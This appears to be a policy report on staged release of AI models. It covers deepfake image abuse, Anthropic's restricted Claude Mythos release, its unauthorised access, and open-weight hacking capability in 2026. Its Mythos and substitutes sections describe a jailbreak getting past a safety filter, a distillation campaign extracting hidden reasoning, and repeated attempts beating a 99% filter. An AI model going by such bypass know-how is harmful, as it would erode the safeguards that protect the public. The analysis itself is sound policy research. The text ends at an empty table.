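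Sharing then spreads the technique. Hackers tend to keep profitable methods to themselves, but people who adapt image models lose nothing when others copy their work, and they gain status among their peers. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* describes how the public release of these tools gave rise to a thriving community that extends them. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai came from 2,804 uploaders. These models averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader, so a few people did the technical work for a very large number of others.

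Communities that abuse children behave in a similar way. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation found just over 100 posts offering adapted models on one forum, and in December 2025 it found 202 such models on a forum it examined. A report reproduced by Stanford CIS describes an American case in which investigators allege that a man used Stable Diffusion with add-ons made by other users. These groups had been collecting and trading images for decades, so the new technology met an existing demand and was, in Rogers's terms, highly compatible with what they were doing.

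Image abuse may seem to have started sooner than misuse in hacking partly because it is detected sooner. Fake images circulate in public or reach their victims, whereas a spy who uses a chatbot to write malware leaves few signs of it, so earlier misuse in hacking may have gone unnoticed. This could explain a gap of some weeks or months. It is a weaker explanation for why image abuse became a mass activity while forum members in 2026 were still complaining that AI had not made them hackers.

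### Three ways to get the same image

Someone who wants such an image can run an open-weight model, pay an "undressing" service or use a mainstream product with weak safeguards. These routes differ in the effort they take and in who can stop them.

| | Open-weight model | Paid service | Grok, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | Some technical effort | Money | An account on X |
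| Who can intervene | Websites that host models | Payment companies, app stores, courts | The developer |
| How lasting the intervention is | Copies remain in use | Services reappear under new names | Lasts as long as the developer maintains it |
| Scale | 14.9 million downloads of models of real people in about two years | 200 million visits to 16 websites in six months | 3.0 million sexualised images in 11 days |

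The figure for paid services comes from a lawsuit that San Francisco's city attorney brought against their operators in August 2024. The last row shows that all three were used on a large scale, but it can't be used to rank them because downloads, visits and images are different units.

Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that takes specialist adaptation from harm that a product makes possible "out of the box", and give Grok as an example of the second. The two kinds of harm also tend to involve different offenders. People who had never considered installing an image model could type a request to Grok underneath a stranger's photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation found that committed abusers of children mostly prefer open-weight models and warn one another against hosted products, because they fear the company will identify them. Some forums ban members who use hosted products. However,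 in January 2026 the foundation also reported finding criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok.

Better safeguards on mainstream products should therefore prevent much casual abuse, mostly of women and schoolgirls, but have much less effect on organised communities. Removing adapted models from public websites has an effect somewhere in between, because it hinders people who would download a ready-made model but could not make one.

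### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggested judging safeguards by the price of fake nudes, which one group was selling for about $1 each in 2023. If prices collapse, a popular free tool has probably stopped blocking requests for such images. The method doesn't require access to a developer's records, and it reflects what offenders can do, whereas a laboratory test may not.

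But a price depends on every alternative the buyer has. A seller cannot charge more for long than the cheapest other way of getting the same image. As a rough formula,

P ≤ min{C_M, C_O, C_R},

where P is the price, C_M the cost to the buyer of getting the image from a mainstream product, C_O the cost of using an open-weight model, and C_R the price charged by a rival seller. Each cost includes the buyer's time and the risk of getting caught.

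Suppose that getting round a mainstream product's safeguards costs a buyer $20 in time and trouble, while using an open-weight model costs $3. The price can't stay above $3. If the developer improves its safeguards and getting round them then costs $40, the price doesn't change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the improvement had achieved nothing. If the developer instead removes the safeguards and the cost falls to 10 cents, the price collapses. An observer can therefore use prices to tell when a mainstream product has become the easiest route, but not to measure how good its safeguards are while an easier route exists.

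The $1 images of 2023 fit this account. Free open-weight models were already available, so buyers were probably paying to avoid setting one up. The price may reflect that inconvenience more than the safeguards on hosted models.

Prices also change as quality improves, video costs more than still images, and new laws lead sellers to charge more for the risk. Some sellers take the money and deliver nothing, so an advertised price may not be a real one. Researchers would have to compare offers of similar quality, and they would have to rely on advertisements because buying the images would harm the people in them. The Grok episode is a reasonable test because its start and end dates are known. If safeguards on mainstream products keep prices up, paid services should have become cheaper or lost customers after 29 December 2025, and partly recovered after 14 January.

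### What withholding or filtering could have changed

Stability AI could have kept Stable Diffusion's weights on its own servers in August 2022. This would have required much better security, since the weights leaked before the release. Other groups were also working on open image models, so keeping the weights secure would probably have delayed the abuse by months or a few years. That delay would still have been worth something, because sexual images can circulate for the rest of a victim's life, and anyone not targeted during the delay would at least have been spared for that long.

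Lawmakers would have needed far more than a six-month delay. In October 2023, British law already forbade AI-generated sexual images of children, but not models adapted to produce them. The government announced a new offence in February 2025, and the bill was still before Parliament in March 2026, 43 months after Stable Diffusion's release. InternetUA describes the ban as in force by October 2026.

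Filtering the training data might have achieved more. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Developers should have removed those images regardless, but a model can combine things it learned separately, so they would also have had to exclude pornography. Skilled users can undo some of this filtering with further training, so it would mainly have stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to do that.

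Filtering has to come before the first release, because people can keep using earlier versions. Stability AI filtered sexual material more strictly for a new version in November 2022, three months after the original, but many users disliked the result and stayed with the earlier models. The Stanford investigators warned that the effects of one early version's training would "be with us for some time to come", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Another article there reports that this version disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, after two AI safety specialists asked why it was still available. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless counted more than three million monthly downloads of the same version on the site at the time of their study.

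Hosting sites can still limit what happens to a model after its release. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Civitai prohibited realistic models of children and had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make abuse images. The researchers found no realistic models of children there. They did find tens of thousands of models of adult women, which the site allowed unless the sample pictures were sexual. The technology was the same in both cases, so enforcement probably accounts for much of the difference, although people who make models of children also have stronger reasons to avoid a public website. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after users had downloaded them about 15 million times.

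Grok is the clearest case in which withholding would have worked. xAI kept the model on its own servers, so it could have tested the editing feature on photographs of real people before launch and blocked requests to undress them. It began restricting the feature after 11 days, which would have been impossible if users had downloaded the weights. Some users would have found another tool, but many of those who made the three million images were probably acting on impulse and would not have looked for one. The restrictions of 14 January applied to X, and Engadget later reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs.

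## The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

xAI restricted Grok's photo editing only after the abuse had begun. Anthropic restricted a model before the public could use it at all. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, and said it had no plans to release it generally. Instead it gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The case is a practical test of two assumptions behind staged release, namely that a restriction holds and that defenders use the time it gives them.

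### What Anthropic withheld and why

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company expected other developers, perhaps including some less committed to safety, to catch up before long. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block Claude Mythos's most dangerous output.

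The release had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were seven large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers maintain much of it.

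Some of the strongest evidence for the decision came from a test on the web browser Firefox. Anthropic had its models try to write working exploits for known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to results quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws, so the test measured how well the models wrote exploits, not how well they found flaws. But in the theory of Allodi, Massacci and Williams, the effort of writing exploits holds back mass attackers, so a model that wrote them this easily could make many neglected flaws worth attacking.

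Mythos Preview was also good at finding vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for exploits overnight and had working ones by morning. These were engineers at an AI company, so this is weak evidence about what novices could do.

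The size of the advance depends on the test. On CyberGym, a standard set of security tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. That is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the difference between two exploits and 181. In outside testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

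### Whether the restriction held

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the first day of its restricted release. The group's members met in a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased AI models. They guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones, and a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors helped them. Fortune (2026) reports that the guess also drew on information stolen by hackers from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

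The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the members had been building simple websites. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. It does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation. The public account of what the group did therefore comes largely from what its members told a journalist.

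For this group the access lag was less than a day, and the public learned of the breach two weeks later. Nobody has tied the group to an attack, so there is no operational lag to measure. That is reassuring about this group, but a criminal with the same contact could presumably have got around the restriction in the same way.

Every additional organisation with access also brings employees and contractors who might let somebody in. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per month of a leak, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a month is

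1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

and with 200 it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the difficulty is real. A developer that wants to help more defenders has to accept a greater risk that outsiders get in too.

Leaked access to a model does less damage than leaked weights, because Anthropic still ran the model and could cut off access once it knew about the leak. The restriction may also have stopped more dangerous people. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model never reached it, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models up to August.

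### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A vulnerability that Mythos Preview finds remains open to attack until someone confirms it, reports it to the software's maintainers and writes a patch, and users install the patch. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard showing how many open-source vulnerabilities have reached each stage except installation. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

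| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of unpatched flaws therefore tripled, even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled.

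Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first reason no longer applies. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched after more than five months. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and may still be missing fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Some reports are also mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, partly because some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

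Garrity (2026) audited the records for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. At the time, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The early headline that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws may therefore overstate the danger considerably, to the extent that it relied on Claude's ratings.

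Garrity also doubted that more than 90% of the checked findings were real, since Anthropic had withdrawn more ledger entries than maintainers had fixed. This objection is weaker because a withdrawal need not mean a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws entries to edit and refile them. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, though that figure includes previously reported bugs and some that maintainers will probably never fix.

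Companies that own their code did better than volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. But there is no overall count of the flaws the partners fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, mixes two counts by treating the 1,596 reports of May as part of the ten thousand serious flaws. The 1,596 were open-source flaws of every severity, while the ten thousand included flaws in the partners' own products.

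Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. This suggests that, at least for ordinary flaws, having too few people to write and check patches limited repairs more than lacking access to the best model did.

None of these figures measures how many users have installed the patches, and Anthropic warns on the dashboard that a patch may not be in wide use. Browsers mostly update themselves, so Mozilla's fixes probably reached most people within weeks. Fixes take longer to reach users of wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that wolfSSL uses to check a website's identity. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer then has to build the new version into its products, and owners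 have to install it. Until they do, the published patch may help attackers find the flaw.

### Who was left out

The first group of partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect such services, had no access in April, according to an Axios report that Tech Brew cites. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks, was already using the model.

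In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which brought in the missing sectors and raised the total to roughly 200. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the programme could still benefit if its software suppliers were members, but only after it had installed their patches.

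### The move to general release

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more join |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, and Mythos 5 goes to vetted defenders |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both after a US government order |
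| 1 July | Both return, Fable 5 with a stricter filter |
| 21 August | Claude Security customers get the use of Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | Three tiers of vetted access for security professionals |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the arrangement in place since June. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. When a Fable user asks about a risky topic, a filter passes the request to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the June version. Mythos users are vetted and have fewer such limits. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic had moved to a public release. Only a week before the launch, the company had written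 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access. By its own account, testers had already been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, so whether the safeguards were good enough was evidently a matter of judgement.

Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched on 9 June. Commey's condition requires defenders to finish their protection before public release or the arrival of a substitute. Project Glasswing would have failed this condition for the unpatched software if Fable 5 had been unrestricted. From that date, users of that software depended on the filter.

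Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got past the filter. They got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. This was apparently the reason for a US government order on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, which forced the company to switch them off for everyone, including defenders who used Mythos 5. Anthropic objected that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

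The government lifted the order on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and its failures are random, someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can look for jailbreaks and shut them down.

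Access for defenders widened over the following months. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund was almost nine times the size of the April donations and aimed more directly at the shortage of people to fix vulnerabilities. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) describes the September versions, which kept the division between public and vetted users. In October, Anthropic moved Project Glasswing members into one tier of a larger Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work.

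Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirmed the split in November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2. Three weeks later, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause does not withdraw Fable 5.2, which means that Anthropic trusts its present filters with the models already on sale but not with the next ones.

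OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in April, introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a restricted model for security work, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The ordinary GPT-5.4 was already public and, as Willison noted, had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI restricted a specialised version, while Anthropic at first restricted the whole model. The difference shrank in June, when both companies had a public model with safeguards and a more permissive one for vetted users.

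### Critics, supporters and the missing comparison

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, supported the restriction, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. He was persuaded partly by people with no stake in Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, had said that AI-written security reports went from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, was spending hours a day on such reports. Their accounts support Willison's view that defenders needed time, but they also weaken the case for withholding this particular model, because the reports were arriving before Anthropic had announced it.

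In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic public-relations move. He said Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. He was right about the patches. His complaint about secrecy is weaker now that Anthropic publishes details of individual flaws once their disclosure period ends. Mozilla's results and the British tests seem to contradict his claim about Mythos's ability, although the Firefox comparisons were with an older Anthropic model, not the best competing models. Stenberg's experience gives Schneier some support, since only one of five findings that Mythos produced in curl was a real vulnerability.

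Neither side can show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April. The lack of known attacks with it up to August could mean that the restriction worked, that few offenders were ready to use such a model, or that Anthropic failed to notice those who did. OpenAI does not provide a comparison, because it was vetting users too.

Counting attacks would not settle the question either. Google found that attackers had exploited about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. If the 629 patched open-source flaws were typical, fixing them would have prevented the exploitation of

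629 / 431 ≈ 1.5

flaws. They are probably more attractive than typical ones, since they are in widely used software, and attackers with a model like Mythos would exploit a larger share. Even ten times as many would be only 15, in a year when attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities by the end of August, and ordinary variation could easily hide that.

In the June expansion, Anthropic chose organisations for their importance. That was a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it makes the benefit of early access much harder to measure, because any later difference between members and non-members may reflect the kind of organisation rather than the access. Anthropic could have run a better test by choosing at random which suitable applicants joined first, then comparing how quickly each group fixed its flaws and how often attackers got in.

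## How soon substitutes arrive, and the attacks of October 2026

Restricting Mythos Preview could only delay attackers until they found a substitute, and the most worrying substitute was an open-weight model. Several groups now estimate how far such models lag behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Measuring the gap in months

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones is to find the earliest closed model that scores as well, then count the months between their releases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company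 network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

The network attack may be harder for open-weight models because it requires them to carry out a plan over many steps. AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or planning ability, and it is less confident in this comparison because it has few simulated networks.

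Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates from a research group that tracks AI progress. They differ by skill too.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
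| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Best available | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's figure for October is higher, but Epoch used different tests, so the gap may not have widened again.

Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, found that open models lag almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. The post also notes that private tests can understate the performance of open-weight models, because testers often use them through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform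 worse than the originals.

A lag in months can be measured only for capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. AISI could measure GLM-5.2's lag because the model had caught up with closed models from the previous winter. It could not measure the lag behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April, and it warned that its figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

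### The June warning and Kimi K3

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and called on organisations to prepare (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). Uren (2026) agreed and also argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot.

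A test the following month suggested that this was premature. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. Their main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and gets credit for each stage on the way to full control. The table combines the results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) with the exact scores from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

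| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to full control, of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 earned its 32.2% in the first row entirely from partial progress, and most attackers need an exploit that fully works. The single complete network attack in the second row is more worrying, because an attacker can try again. At a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

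That 10% is very rough because it rests on one success in ten attempts, and the simulated network had no defenders who might have noticed the nine failures. But attempts are cheap to repeat, at about $46 each with GLM-5.2 by AISI's estimate, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the figures compare what the models can do rather than what an offender can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An open-weight model may therefore be more useful to someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, even if it scores much lower.

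Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen members of Russian-language hacking forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. The article appeared on 25 June, so the trial lag was under four weeks.

### Checking Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic forecast that rivals would match Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Counted from the model's announcement in April, that means between October 2026 and April 2027.

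OpenAI took less than a month to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest short tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. However, GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so it was a substitute only for people who could get round the safeguards.

How soon open-weight substitutes arrive depends on the test used to compare them. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained partly on hacking exercises in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1%. By that measure, an open-weight developer caught up in a little over four months.

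CyberGym is a poor test of whether two strong models are equal, though, because it showed a much smaller lead for Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6 than the Firefox test did. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks in another test, ExploitGym, within two hours each, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. If GLM-5.3, released in August, trails closed models by the six to seven months that Epoch estimates, it is level with those of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

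GLM-5.3 could nevertheless do some of what had made Mythos Preview alarming. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. The two experiments differ too much to rank the models, but anyone can now download GLM-5.3.

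Anthropic's forecast was therefore far too long for a closed rival but about right for open-weight models. If open-weight models continue to lag by six to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026, at the short end of the forecast.

### What shortens the gap and what lengthens it

A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Its model can learn from the finished answers, so the developer doesn't have to discover how to produce them. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign, detected by OpenAI on 1 July, in which participants got OpenAI's models to reveal reasoning that the company normally hides. OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached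 15,000 by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July.

OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence. Even if OpenAI is right, most of the campaign came after Kimi K3's release, so that part could only have helped a later model.

Distillation may work less well for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. Plausibly, a closed model's safeguards block working exploits from its answers, so a model trained on those answers has few examples to learn from. If so, restricting a model delays attackers both by denying them access to it and by slowing the people building substitutes.

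Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the gap by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is very little time to repair software, given that most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported had no known patch after months.

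Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, by removing hacking-related material from its training data and practice environments. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The measures doubled the failure rate, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Much of a model's hacking ability evidently comes from its general coding ability.

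Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let skilled users try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, as users of filtered image models did. The measure delays attackers only if other developers do something similar, which China's government may push them to do. In mid-October it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities.

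### What defenders disclosed in October

So many serious software flaws became public in the third week of October that people began to talk about "Black October". Much of the news was about flaws that defenders had disclosed rather than attacks.

The most alarming flaws were a pair known as PHP2Shell. They affect PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and let a stranger run commands on the server. In this case, the models used to find the flaws are known, and defenders were using them. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, both found the flaws using frontier models, and names GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was taking part in an OpenAI programme to secure open-source software, and Wiz belongs to Google.

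Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's small team of core developers could not agree on a repair, partly because any change might break other software and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run commands. The AI-assisted review in August 2026 made the problem more urgent. The models' main contribution here was showing that the flaw could be exploited.

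The defenders had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October, but someone revealed their existence on the discussion site Hacker News two days earlier. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), PHP issued a warning that evening and scheduled the patches for the following afternoon. The foundation that supports PHP also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too early.

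Few server owners could react that fast. On 22 October the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a repaired version. Other owners, including several governments and some Japanese banks, switched off their websites as a precaution, which caused much of the disruption that week.

GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, disclosed a separate flaw the same week. It affects 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Another discovery concerned eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Some of its encryption keys were trivially weak, and a researcher reported breaking them with a single request to Claude, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written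 summary of an AI newsletter.

### What attackers did

Attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak and before the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Someone outside the agreed circle may have learned of the flaws early or found them independently. The attempts do not show which of these happened, or whether the person used AI.

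Most of the exploit attempts that followed had no known effect. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes decoy servers that received attempts from only nine addresses in 48 hours. Cloudflare, which handles far more traffic, counted millions of attempts, but Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack but later retracted the claim.

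The main reason, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), is that most of the exploits in circulation worked only where a protection that servers normally use was absent or weakened. This protection places a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. Researchers at VulnCheck had found a way past it, but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that did the same. Many of the attempts came from botnets, including one running Mirai, that were searching for more machines to infect.

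The first reported successes came within a week. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and had reached a network linked to the US government. Allodi and colleagues' theory would predict this pattern, in which mass attackers get stuck on an exploit that takes substantial work but a well-resourced group finds the work worthwhile.

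The clearest evidence of AI-run attacks comes from a campaign unrelated to the PHP flaws. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. They used DeepSeek models and Claude Code, and the campaign cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

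| Date in 2026 | Event | Status | AI on the attackers' side |
|---|---|---|---|
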